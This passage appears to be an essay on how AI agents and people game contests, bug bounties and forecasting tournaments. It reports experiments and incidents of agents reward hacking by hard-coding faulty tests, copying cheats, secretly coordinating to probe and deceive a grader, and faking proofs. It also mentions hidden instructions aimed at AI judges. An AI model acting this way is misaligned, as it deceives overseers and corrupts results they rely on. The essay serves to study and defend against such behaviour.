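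Only about 1% of the platform's comparisons involve any particular model, so an attacker who votes only on those would need about a hundred comparisons for every useful vote. Min, Pang and colleagues describe a more efficient method in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. The rating system links all the models, so a vote between two others can also move the target up or down. An attacker who chooses votes for this effect could improve a model's rank with a few hundred votes. Both groups worked with past data or simulations and did not rig the live ranking. Huang and colleagues also helped the platform make such attacks harder, for example by requiring users to prove that they are human, though that defense wouldn't work in a contest where the voters are supposed to be AI agents.

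### Making false identities expensive

In November 2026 Circle's researchers proposed a different defense for markets in which agents buy services from each other. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) analyzed 66 million payments, half of them for a cent or less. Many simple ratings based on such payments are easy to fake. If a market ranks services by number of customers, an operator can create a thousand customers and have them pay its own service, losing only the transaction fees.

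Anduin counts a customer's payments to a new service only if that customer has also paid a service the buyer already uses, and only up to a limit based on those payments. Fake customers must therefore give real money to businesses that the attacker doesn't control. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends m dollars this way can't push its rating above m, however many identities it divides the money among.

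They calculated that putting a fake service at the top of the recommendations for 813 buyers, who had spent $41,331 between them, would cost $8,259 under the best version of Anduin and $358 under a standard method that recommends whatever similar customers use. Anduin was also about as good as the standard method at predicting which new service a buyer would choose next. It ranked the right one first for about 23% of buyers, although a popular service is not necessarily a good one.

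The protection is weaker for less ambitious attacks. An attacker could get into every buyer's top 25 for $554, or to the top of the biggest buyer's list for $291, about 2% of what that buyer had spent. The proof also assumes that no honest customer has paid the attacker's service. An operator could win honest customers by selling something useful and cheap, then exploit the good rating.

Contest organizers can apply the same principle by giving more weight to votes from accounts with a record that takes effort to build, such as honest participation in several earlier contests. This disadvantages newcomers, who have no record, a problem Ramji and colleagues acknowledge in their own market. Organizers also have to compare the cost of an attack with the prize. Someone who spends $8,259 on an attack could still profit if the prize is $30,000, so even a guaranteed minimum cost may not be high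 enough.

### Identity checks, fees and sealed entries

Identity checks address the problem more directly, but they can show only that a person exists, not who controls that person's entry. If strangers will lend their identities for $50 each, 20 verified votes cost $1,000. Organizers of small contests can save effort by checking only the winners before paying them. This stops one operator from collecting several prizes under invented names, but it misses accounts that only voted.

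Entry fees can deter honest contestants while failing to deter people who enter copies. Suppose 20 equally good contestants compete for $10,000, so each expects to win $500. If one operator secretly enters a second copy of an agent, and luck affects each copy independently, the operator's chance of winning rises from 1 in 20 to 2 in 21. The copy is therefore worth about $452. If building an entry costs $200 and copying it costs nothing, a $350 fee would keep out honest contestants, who would lose $50 on average, but the operator would still gain about $100 from the copy. A fee that rose with each extra entry would target copies better, but the operator could avoid the increase by entering each copy under a new name. Returnable deposits are fairer if the organizer can later identify copies.

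Comparing entries often works better than checking names. An organizer can run the entries on the same inputs and look closely at any that behave almost identically. Similar entries don't prove common control, since two honest operators may enter the same model. But the organizer can state in advance that near-identical entries share one prize place, which removes much of the benefit of entering duplicates without requiring proof of who owns them.

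Organizers can also keep entries secret until the deadline. Contestants first publish a digital fingerprint of their entry, which commits them to it without revealing its contents, and submit the entry itself later. This stops rivals from copying the entry, but it doesn't stop one operator from competing under 20 accounts.

Secret ballots help prevent vote trading between strangers. Agents in Circle's hackathon voted in public, so anyone who agreed to a swap could check that the other side had kept the deal. With a secret ballot, an agent can break its promise without the other side seeing, which makes such promises much less reliable. The organizer should still keep a record of the votes, because patterns such as 20 accounts always voting together may be the only sign that they have one owner.

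### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can cheat together even when their operators haven't planned to collude, because seeing one agent cheat successfully may lead another to cheat. The most detailed evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with six commercial models. The total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once per round it played, and about 80% of that total used GPT-5.6 Luna.

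Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited code that singled out the test's inputs and required the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could report the problem or submit a correct program that failed the test. Writing code that returned whatever the faulty test expected counted as cheating.

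When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid also put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. In the first round, 33% cheated, although the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When lone agents were given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team members with an empty record weren't given it, 4 of 68 cheated. Many agents apparently treated the sentence as permission to cheat, although the rule against cheating still applied.

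In later rounds, 94% of agents who could see an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This exaggerates the effect somewhat, because teams in which nobody had cheated may have had problems where cheating was harder or less tempting. In a better comparison, Vaid chose what the record contained. When the record held no accepted cheat, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, and when Vaid added one, 96% did. The same change raised GPT-5.6 Terra's rate from 17% to 58% and GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86%.

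Other experiments changed one detail at a time. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the results included:

| Change | Agents that cheated without it | Agents that cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A note saying that the test was known to be faulty | 95% | 81% |
| An honest agent's warning in the team chat, when the cheat had no label | 64% | 21% |
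| The cheater's endorsement of the cheat in the team chat | 64% | 63% |

The timing of a warning mattered a lot. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted one. Repeating a warning also helped. When the cheat was unlabeled, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two.

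Agents may copy cheats because they take the label as a sign that the system tolerates cheating, or because the record shows them a program that works when all their own have failed. Both reasons seem to matter, since agents were much more likely to copy a cheat labeled accepted, but most still copied one labeled rejected. They also copied cheats written by another agent (48 of 84 cases) much more often than cheats written by the experimenters (11 of 84).

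Vaid also had an AI reviewer read the submissions. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats (34%) also cheated. The rejected cheats may not have influenced all 59, but it is hard to tell how many they did, because this experiment had no comparison group with an empty record and 33% in the earlier teams had cheated before seeing anything. Still, the result shows that catching a cheat is not enough to keep other agents honest.

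### Larger groups and new tasks

To see how far one cheat could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbors, without labels, over several rounds. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. When they posted warnings, the share ended at 12%.

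Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for agents with none. Vaid did not assign neighbors' behavior at random in this comparison, and an agent that cheated early could have influenced its neighbors rather than the reverse. But the planted cheater and the effect of the warnings make it likely that much of the apparent spread was real. Seeing teammates fail honestly also had some effect. When agents could see six failing teammates, 14% cheated, and none did when the record was empty.

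The evidence on whether cheating carries over to new tasks is mixed. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of second problems, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% for agents that had never seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents that faced a second problem cheated. Whether cheating carries over therefore seems to depend on what remains in the agent's context, and an organizer may be able to remove most of the effect by restarting the agent.

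### Differences between models and a test that found no copying

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was visible. Every OpenAI model and both small open models cheated more when one was visible. But Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did in an experiment by Hu and colleagues (2026) that Vaid cites, so Claude models in general can't be assumed to resist copying. The two experiments used different model versions and settings, and neither supports a lasting ranking of companies.

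A smaller test seems at first to contradict Vaid. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 200 times to fix a failing test in a small program that calculated sales tax. Two tests implied a rate of 15%, but a third expected a tax of 16 on a price of 100, so an agent that left the tests alone could pass only by treating that price as a special case. In some runs the program already contained a similar special case, with a comment that someone had approved it. No agent added another.

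Mawer's result doesn't contradict Vaid's. Mawer tested only Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and the Claude model in Vaid's experiments didn't copy cheats either. The precedent was also weaker, since it was an old line of code rather than a teammate's answer to the same problem. Only 80 runs had the old special case in their code, so a true copying rate of up to about 4% could still have produced no cases. A useful replication would give GPT-5.6 Luna the same project.

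Mawer's more worrying result is that none of the 80 agents removed the old special case. If contestants build on shared code, an organizer can't rely on later agents to clean up an accepted cheat, even when those agents are honest. Mawer also points out that news reports about copying in Vaid's teams missed that a third of the agents cheated before there was anything to copy, after reading what the system would accept.

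### Two larger outbreaks

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved far more communication than Vaid's experiments allowed. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents separate during a cybersecurity test, but about 1,200 of them found a way to share messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files, and estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the grader worked, not to steal the answers.

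The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the grader would check how they had reached an answer as well as whether it was right. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up this check, so the agents spent much of their effort using deception to get past a check that didn't exist. An organizer who leaves contestants to guess how the grader works may therefore get more tampering. It seems safer to describe the kinds of checks openly and keep the test material secret.

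Some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. A contestant trying to win wouldn't usually do this for a rival, but it would make sense for agents that had the same operator or whose training rewarded teamwork. Anderson notes that OpenAI blames part of the behavior on training that taught agents to work under the direction of other agents.

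It is less clear how much the agents corrupted each other. Anderson points out that an agent probably wouldn't have found the messages unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The agents that joined may have been the ones most willing to cheat, and the messages may mainly have given them better methods. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter chose which agents saw a cheat.

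A group of 100 Google DeepMind agents was proving mathematical statements, and the system automatically added every accepted proof to a library that all of them could read. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent found that it could make an unproved conjecture trivially true by changing the meaning of the symbols in the statement. The checker accepted the result because the text of the statement looked the same. Other agents then found the false proofs in the library while looking for good techniques, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

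Honest agents may notice such a cheat but be unable to stop it. In one case Vaid mentions, agents reported a cheat to the rest of their group but could not remove it. Organizers should give contestants a private way to report a flaw, and should suspend acceptance after a report until someone has checked it.

### What contestants should see

In a contest for prizes, agents usually shouldn't see each other's entries before the deadline. Secrecy prevents them from copying each other's cheats and makes them more likely to try different approaches. It is a drawback when the organizer wants agents to build on each other's work, as in a search for a difficult proof. The organizer should then add an entry to the shared collection only after it has passed hidden tests, as Vaid recommends.

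An organizer who finds a cheat in the collection should remove it, not just mark it as rejected. Nobody seems to have tested whether removal stops the spread, but agents that never open the entry can't copy it from there. Agents that have already read it may keep cheating, so the organizer should restart them without their earlier conversation and check any notes they carry over. The organizer should also tell all contestants what the flaw is and which rule forbids using it. This message should go out twice before the grader accepts any more entries, rather than wait for a full investigation.

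Scores are harder to handle because agents may infer from a sudden perfect score that the grader has a weakness, even if the leaderboard doesn't show how the leader did it. Organizers can hold back unusually high scores until they have inspected the entries. They should also be careful about showing that everyone has failed, since agents in Vaid's experiments cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail. If nobody can solve a task, it is probably broken, and organizers should withdraw it.

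Organizers should word the rules as carefully as they control access to other entries. They can tell agents that the visible tests are for practice, that hidden tests decide the prize, and that an agent can report a faulty test without losing its place in the contest. They shouldn't say that they accept whatever passes the visible tests. Organizers also need to check what agents share without anyone intending it, such as a common store of downloaded software, because hiding the entries achieves little if agents can leave each other messages there.

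## Bounties: paying for each valid report

The main danger in a bounty is a flood of doubtful reports rather than sabotage. AI agents have made such reports very easy to write, and in 2026 several well-known bug bounties stopped paying, cut their rewards or restricted who could earn them. AI also helped bug hunters (the people and agents who look for flaws) find many real flaws that year, so organizers can't simply ban its use.

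### From report to payment

Most bug bounties handle a report in much the same way. The hunter describes the flaw and ideally supplies a reproducer, a small program that triggers it. Someone then does triage, which means checking that the flaw is real and that the bounty covers it. Next, the organizer checks whether anyone has already reported it, because usually only the first reporter gets paid. Finally, the organizer decides how severe the flaw is, which determines the payment. Either side can cheat at every step:

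| Step | What a hunter can do | What the organizer or its staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Send guesses in bulk, and open a new account after a ban | Change the rules after reading the report |
| Triage | Fake the evidence, or hide instructions to an AI judge in the report | Reject a valid report to save money |
| Duplicate check | Report one flaw several times in different words | Pretend to have known about the flaw, or steal the report |
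| Severity | Exaggerate the danger | Understate it |
| Payment | Threaten to publish the flaw | Fix the flaw and delay paying |

### When a report is worth sending

Suppose a valid report earns a bounty B, and any report costs c to write and send. The hunter also puts up a deposit D, which the organizer returns if the report is valid and keeps if it isn't. If the report has a probability p of being valid, the hunter's expected profit is

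pB − (1 − p)D − c

The report is therefore worth sending when

p > (D + c) / (B + D)

With a bounty of $1,000 and an agent that can produce a report for $0.10, the results are:

| Deposit | Lowest chance of being valid at which a report pays | Expected profit from a report with a 1% chance | Expected profit from a report with a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | $10 | $900 |
| $20 | 2% | −$10 | $898 |
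| $100 | 9% | −$89 | $890 |

Without a deposit, an operator can break even when just one in 10,000 reports is valid, and the organizer has to read the other 9,999. Halving the bounty hardly helps, because it raises the break-even rate only to one in 5,000. A $100 deposit stops the guessing but costs a careful hunter only $10 on average.

A deposit also gives hunters a reason to check their work. If a report has a 20% chance of being valid, checking it first has an 80% chance of saving the $100 deposit, so the check is worth up to $80. Without a deposit, checking saves an average of only eight cents in sending costs.

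The formula assumes that triage never makes mistakes. If triage accepts one worthless report in 50, a nonsense report earns $20 on average, and a $20 deposit no longer deters it. A $10,000 bounty would need a deposit of more than $200.

### How AI changed curl's bounty

curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes in *The pressure* and earlier posts how AI-written reports affected the project. Between April 2019 and January 2026, curl's bounty paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. For most of that time, somewhat more than 15% of reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, while the number of reports rose sharply.

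Many of these reports were what Stenberg calls "AI slop". In May 2025 he wrote that curl had never received a valid report made with AI help (quoted in Willison, 2025). He began asking hunters whether they had used AI and banning those who sent slop. But according to the news site LWN, hunters stopped admitting to AI use after three or four reports, and anyone he banned could open a new account the next day. Even with a 5% chance of success, a report was worth about $57 on average, hundreds of times what an agent might spend on it.

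curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026. After it reopened its HackerOne page in March, without rewards, the reports were much better. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, said that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now used AI.

Stenberg suspects that money was a large part of the problem. Google's experience supports him, because better models had evidently not ended slop there while a reward was still on offer. In October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its bounty for open-source software. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes the company as saying that the "vast majority" of the growing number of automated reports were invalid.

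But other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby and Rails, had not seen the rise in reports that curl saw during 2025, so money can't be the whole explanation. AI models also improved while curl was changing its rules, so the reports it received might have improved without those changes.

Ending the bounty didn't reduce the workload for long either. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate. It took no reports in July, a break Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss*. Since October 26 it has asked hunters to report less serious flaws publicly, so that more people can help assess and fix them.

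### Real flaws among the noise

By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as its bounty had paid for in nearly seven years. Luna Tong at Anthropic used the company's OSS Scanner to find one of the worst. Under rare conditions, the flaw let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. curl rated it high severity and paid no bounty for it.

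The scanner's next results were less impressive. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that it sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in November. The team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs at all, and the last was wrong, with a suggested fix that would have created the vulnerability it described. So 41 reports identified a real problem, but only five identified the kind that a bug bounty pays for.

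In June, a security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl in cooperation with OpenAI. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, this produced 22 issues, and curl treated one as a confirmed vulnerability. Neither group was competing for a bounty from curl, so AI-assisted hunters can overstate their findings even without a reward.

Figures from whole platforms go back further. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, collected some from before language models. Rice, in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, gives more recent ones for HackerOne, which he co-founded:

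| Reports | Share that were valid |
|---|---|
| Bugcrowd's public bounties, 2013 to mid-2015 | About 65% |
| HackerOne, before it acted against invalid reports in 2015 | 46% |
| HackerOne, after it did so | About 75% |
| curl, before 2025 | Over 15% |
| curl, 2025 | Below 5% |
| HackerOne, March 2026 | About 25% |
| Anthropic's scan of curl, November 2026 | 11% |

These figures aren't strictly comparable. HackerOne's 2026 figure includes only "valid, exploitable" flaws, while the older ones include every report the platform didn't mark as invalid. The trend within HackerOne is more informative. It received 46,947 reports in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, but Rice says the valid share held steady. So valid reports must have risen from about 6,700 to 11,700, and other reports from about 20,000 to 35,200. AI seems to have increased both useful reports and noise, at least on average.

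### What other bounties changed

Some bounties have suspended payments. The Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies fund, had paid more than $1.5 million since 2012 for flaws in open-source projects. It stopped accepting submissions in March 2026 because AI was making flaws easier to find and projects also needed help fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js then paused its own bounty, which had depended on that money, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. heise online's *Due to AI* says that Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended payments because of invalid AI-generated reports.

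GitHub, a platform for sharing code, kept paying but split its bounty into two tiers. From July 27, a critical flaw in the public program earned $10,000 instead of $20,000 to $30,000 or more, while invited hunters could still earn $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). The cut alone would do little to deter low-effort guesses. The invitation is a better incentive because GitHub (2026) reserves it for hunters who consistently do good work. A hunter who expects to find one critical flaw a year would lose at least $20,000 a year by losing that status, so the status works like a large deposit that nobody has to pay in advance.

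Other organizers demand more from each report. GitHub asks for a working proof that the flaw is exploitable, and Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) announced higher standards for quality and novelty. If a convincing proof costs $20 to build even when the flaw isn't real, a false report for a $1,000 bounty is worth submitting only if it has at least a 2% chance of success, about the same as with a $20 deposit. The organizer can also run the proof automatically. But honest hunters must pay to build proofs too, and the cost will probably fall as agents improve.

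Organizers can also reduce the cost of triage. The software company Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes an AI system that triages each report for $2 and matches human decisions 85% of the time. That rate may be less impressive than it sounds, because a program that rejected every report would be right 75% of the time if a quarter of reports were valid, and more than 95% of the time at curl's 2025 rate. Organizers should measure how many valid reports such a system rejects, and until then they should probably use it to decide which reports people read first.

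### Whom deposits exclude, and wrong rejections

Few of these organizers introduced a deposit, although it should work well according to the formula. Stenberg considered charging hunters but decided against it, because international payments and refunds would create more work and a charge would keep out some people with real findings. A company that runs hundreds of agents can easily afford a $100 deposit, but a student in a poor country may not be able to. Waiving the deposit for hunters with a good record doesn't help newcomers, and waiving it for every first report encourages hunters to create Sybil identities.

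The bounty for the Ethereum blockchain requires hunters to make a payment before submitting a report. This payment, called a "burn transaction", destroys the money instead of giving it to the organizer, so a dishonest organizer can't run a bounty just to collect deposits. The drawback is that even hunters with valid reports get no refund.

Deposits make wrong rejections more harmful. If the organizer wrongly rejects a share r of valid reports, a report is worth sending only when

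p > (D + c) / ((1 − r)(B + D))

With a $100 deposit and one in five valid reports wrongly rejected, the threshold rises from 9% to 11%. A hunter with a real flaw expects $780 instead of $1,000, and $200 of that $220 loss comes from missed bounties. Hunters may accept a deposit, but they won't spend weeks searching for flaws if they can't trust the triage. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) found in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* that communication problems, including disputes and slow replies, were hunters' most serious difficulty.

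Organizers should therefore return the deposit for honest mistakes. Suppose curl had paid $1,000 per vulnerability and required a $100 deposit per report. Anthropic would have earned $5,000 from its 45 reports. It would have lost $4,000 in deposits if curl had kept the deposit for every report it didn't confirm as a vulnerability, but only $400 if curl had returned the deposit for ordinary bugs. The second rule seems fairer, since curl wants to fix those bugs too.

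Hunters also need protection against false claims that a flaw was already known. In its rules for Firedancer, a piece of blockchain software, the bounty platform Immunefi requires the organizer either to show evidence that the issue had already been reported and acknowledged or to treat the report as valid.

### Getting hunters to check their reports

Laszka and colleagues modeled how hunters divide their time between finding possible flaws and checking them. In their main example, one in five discoveries is a real flaw. A valid report is worth 10 to the organizer, reading any report costs 1, and the bounty is about 2. If invalid reports carry no penalty, hunters never check anything, because checking takes time and doesn't earn them more.

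The model compares three remedies. The organizer can accept reports only from hunters with a sufficiently accurate record, limit how many reports each hunter sends, or charge for each invalid report, which has the same effect as keeping a deposit. The organizer's largest gains over having no remedy were:

| Remedy | All hunters check equally well | Some hunters check less well |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | 70% | 31% |
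| Limit on reports | 55% | 13% |
| Charge for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

The charge works best when hunters differ, because each can decide how much checking is worthwhile instead of meeting one standard. The limit is risky because setting it slightly wrong can leave the organizer worse off than having no limit. Hunters can also get around a limit by using extra accounts, and they can get around an accuracy requirement by padding their record with trivial reports.

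The charge can be fairly small. In the example with equally skilled hunters, their equations imply that a charge of about 8% of the bounty is enough to make hunters check everything. Hunters then spend less time searching, and the number of valid reports falls by 29%, but the organizer is still better off because it no longer has to read invalid reports. If a valid report were worth more than about 17 instead of 10 and the bounty stayed the same, the organizer would do better to accept the invalid reports. Organizers of bounties on critical software should therefore be careful about strict penalties.

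### How hunters move between bounties

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public bounties on HackerOne. Discoveries typically peaked within weeks of a bounty's launch, then declined roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a bounty produces about a fifth as many discoveries in its 52nd week as in its first.

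Flaws found later earned more on average, but not enough to make up for how much harder they were to find. For example, if each discovery makes the next one 20% less likely and raises its reward by 10%, the expected reward falls by 12% each time and is almost halved after five discoveries. Hunters therefore tended to move on to newer bounties.

This pattern offers another explanation for curl's low share of valid reports in 2025, which is that hunters may have already found the easy flaws. Stenberg raises this possibility too. But the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026 show that many flaws remained for hunters with better tools. Maillart and colleagues argue that large crowds find more flaws because each hunter brings different skills. A new AI model may have a similar effect to a crowd of new hunters, so organizers should expect a burst of reports after a major model release as well as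 after a bounty's launch.

Many copies of the same model add less, because they tend to find the same flaws. A volunteer who triages 20 to 40 reports a week for Node.js writes that almost all are now AI-written and that there are usually three to five duplicates (Adventures in Nodeland, *Triaging the AI Horde*, 2026). If five hunters find the same flaw and only the first earns $1,000, they earn $200 each on average. If the other four also lose a $100 deposit, the average falls to $120. Organizers should return deposits for duplicates, since being second isn't a sign of carelessness.

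### Planted flaws and stolen reports

A dishonest bounty hunter can create the flaw that gets reported. They can hide a mistake in code they contribute to an open-source project, then have a partner report it. If reviewers miss one such mistake in ten, a $1,000 bounty makes each attempt worth $100 on average. AI makes this easier because one operator can run both an agent that writes code and an agent that reports flaws. University of Minnesota researchers sent Linux reviewers deliberately flawed code to test them, although not for a bounty. Linux maintainers responded in 2021 by banning contributions from the university.

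Organizers can refuse to pay hunters for flaws in code that they or their agents wrote, but hunters can get around this rule by using a partner's account. Organizers can also pay only for flaws that have been in released software for several months. This gives other people time to find a planted flaw first, but it also discourages hunters from checking new code.

Organizers can estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered by planting some in an unused copy of the software. If hunters find eight of ten planted flaws and 40 real ones, the software probably has about 50 real flaws, ten of them undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. Reports of planted flaws also show how often triage rejects valid findings.

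Staff who handle reports can steal them. In July 2022 HackerOne disclosed that one of its employees had read hunters' reports and then submitted the same flaws to the affected companies under another name to collect bounties. The employee had access for less than three months and contacted seven customers. HackerOne began investigating after a customer complained about a threatening message, and it used access records to identify the employee. Organizers should log who opens each report and limit access to those who need it. They should also log and limit access to AI triage systems, since anyone who controls one could copy thousands of reports.

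### Disputes over severity

Hunters have a reason to exaggerate severity, and Stenberg told LWN that they call every flaw they report critical because they dream of a large payout. An organizer can discourage this by making the deposit proportional to the bounty claimed. Suppose a minor flaw pays $500, a serious one pays $5,000, and the deposit is 10% of the bounty claimed. A hunter who describes a minor flaw as serious gains $4,500 if the reviewers believe it and loses an extra $450 if they don't. The extra deposit makes exaggeration worthwhile only if it has more than a 9% chance of succeeding, rather than any chance at all.

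An organizer can also save money by understating severity. curl now assesses less serious flaws in public, and Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* invites anyone to object. The team will reconsider a rating if the argument is convincing. But curl has also raised its standard for calling a problem a vulnerability, to reduce its workload. A paying organizer that does this should judge each report by the standard in force when the hunter sent it. Similarly, when GitHub cut its payments, it kept the old terms for reports already in the queue.

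### Scoring repairs in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Much of the work after a valid report is fixing the flaw. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, rewarded this work in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. In the final, AI systems from seven teams worked without human help to find and repair flaws that the organizers had planted in real open-source software.

A proven flaw earned up to 2 points and a working repair up to 6. Both lost value with time, down to half at the deadline. A repair had to stop the attack without breaking the program. Teams could earn further points by assessing flaw reports that the organizers supplied and by matching flaws to their repairs. DARPA then multiplied each team's points on a piece of software by

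1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. A team that was wrong half the time kept 94% of its points, while one that was wrong nine times out of ten kept only 34%. This rule tolerates occasional guesses but punishes floods of them, and nobody has to put up any money. It wouldn't work as well in an open bounty, because a hunter who has earned nothing has nothing to lose.

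The systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers hadn't planted. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, so the points affected the prize money only by determining each team's rank.

### A fixed prize pool in the Gray Swan challenge

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan held a challenge that counted each success, as a bounty does, but capped the total payout. Almost 2,000 participants tried to make 22 AI models break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded.

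Gray Swan divided $171,800 among several leaderboards. Some prizes depended on a participant's total successes, and others on reaching a certain number of successes, being fast or being the first to break a model. The pool comes to about $2.77 per success and just under ten cents per attempt, so if participants had spent $0.10 on each attempt, their total spending would have slightly exceeded the prize money. A bounty of $1,000 per success would have cost Gray Swan $62 million.

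Prizes based on the number of successes reward participants for reusing an attack. One template, with small changes, worked in 58% of the jobs on one Gemini model. Reusing attacks is useful if the organizer wants to know how widely they work, and the prizes for being first still gave participants a reason to look for new ones. But in an ordinary bug bounty, the organizer should pay once for each underlying flaw, however many ways a hunter finds to trigger it.

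AI judges made the first decision on each attempt, and participants could appeal to human experts from the UK and US governments' AI safety institutes. This saved the experts' time, but appeals correct only wrongful rejections, since participants who win by mistake have no reason to complain. When the researchers later built a benchmark from the successful attacks, they used a stricter AI judge to filter the attacks first, which suggests that the original judges had accepted some weak ones. Organizers can estimate how often judges wrongly accept entries by having experts check a random sample of the winners. If 2% of the 62,000 successes were mistakes, a sample of 200 would contain about four.

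## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

Someone has to judge every bug report, but a forecasting tournament can score entries mostly by comparing them with later events. When contestants forecast in January how many cars Tesla will deliver by the end of March, they can't steal the answer, because it doesn't exist yet. Hardly any of them could change the number of deliveries, and the organizers score everyone against the same number.

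Scoring forecasts against a later event outside the competition is one of the best ways to judge them. But contestants may still gain from dishonest forecasts if prizes depend on rank, and some may be able to influence the event or the people who record its outcome.

### Scores that reward honest forecasts

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best average score by reporting the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a sensible-looking rule that is not proper, in which the score equals the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever happened. Under this rule, someone who believes that a die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six would average 0.72 by reporting that probability, but 0.80 by reporting 5%.

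The Brier score, or squared error, is proper. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability p, but reports q, expects a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Lower scores are better. The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if q = p. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects a score of 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.40 for reporting 100%.

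### How a prize for first place breaks them

Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event is 60% likely, and the one with the best Brier score wins the whole prize. If all ten report 60%, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of winning a random tiebreak. If one of them reports 100% instead, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, which raises their chance of winning to 60% but worsens their expected score from 0.24 to 0.40.

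The others can exaggerate too. If six report 100% and four report 0%, each again has a 10% chance of winning, and none of them can improve that chance by changing their forecast alone. But their average expected score has doubled to 0.48.

The best forecaster may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 50%. If one contestant reports 50% and two others exaggerate, reporting 90% and 10%, the contestant who reported 90% wins if the event happens and the one who reported 10% wins if it doesn't.

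Adding questions makes wild exaggeration less attractive, but slight exaggeration can still improve a forecaster's chance of winning. If the ten forecasters face 100 independent events that they all consider 60% likely, one who reports 61% for every event beats the others 46% of the time. The exaggeration works because the other nine all report 60%. Identical forecasts would be unusual among people, but nearly identical ones are more plausible among bots that run on the same model and read the same news.

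*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes a contestant who used this kind of strategy to win Kaggle's 2017 contest on the US college basketball tournament. He modeled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the prize-winning top five. An AI agent could easily do the same search.

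How much exaggeration harms the organizer depends on what the forecasts are for. In the example with one event, the ten exaggerated forecasts still average 60%. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones, though better ways of combining forecasts can benefit from honest forecasts. An organizer who wants to find a good forecaster is worse off, because the winner may just have gambled successfully.

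### Choosing the winner by lottery

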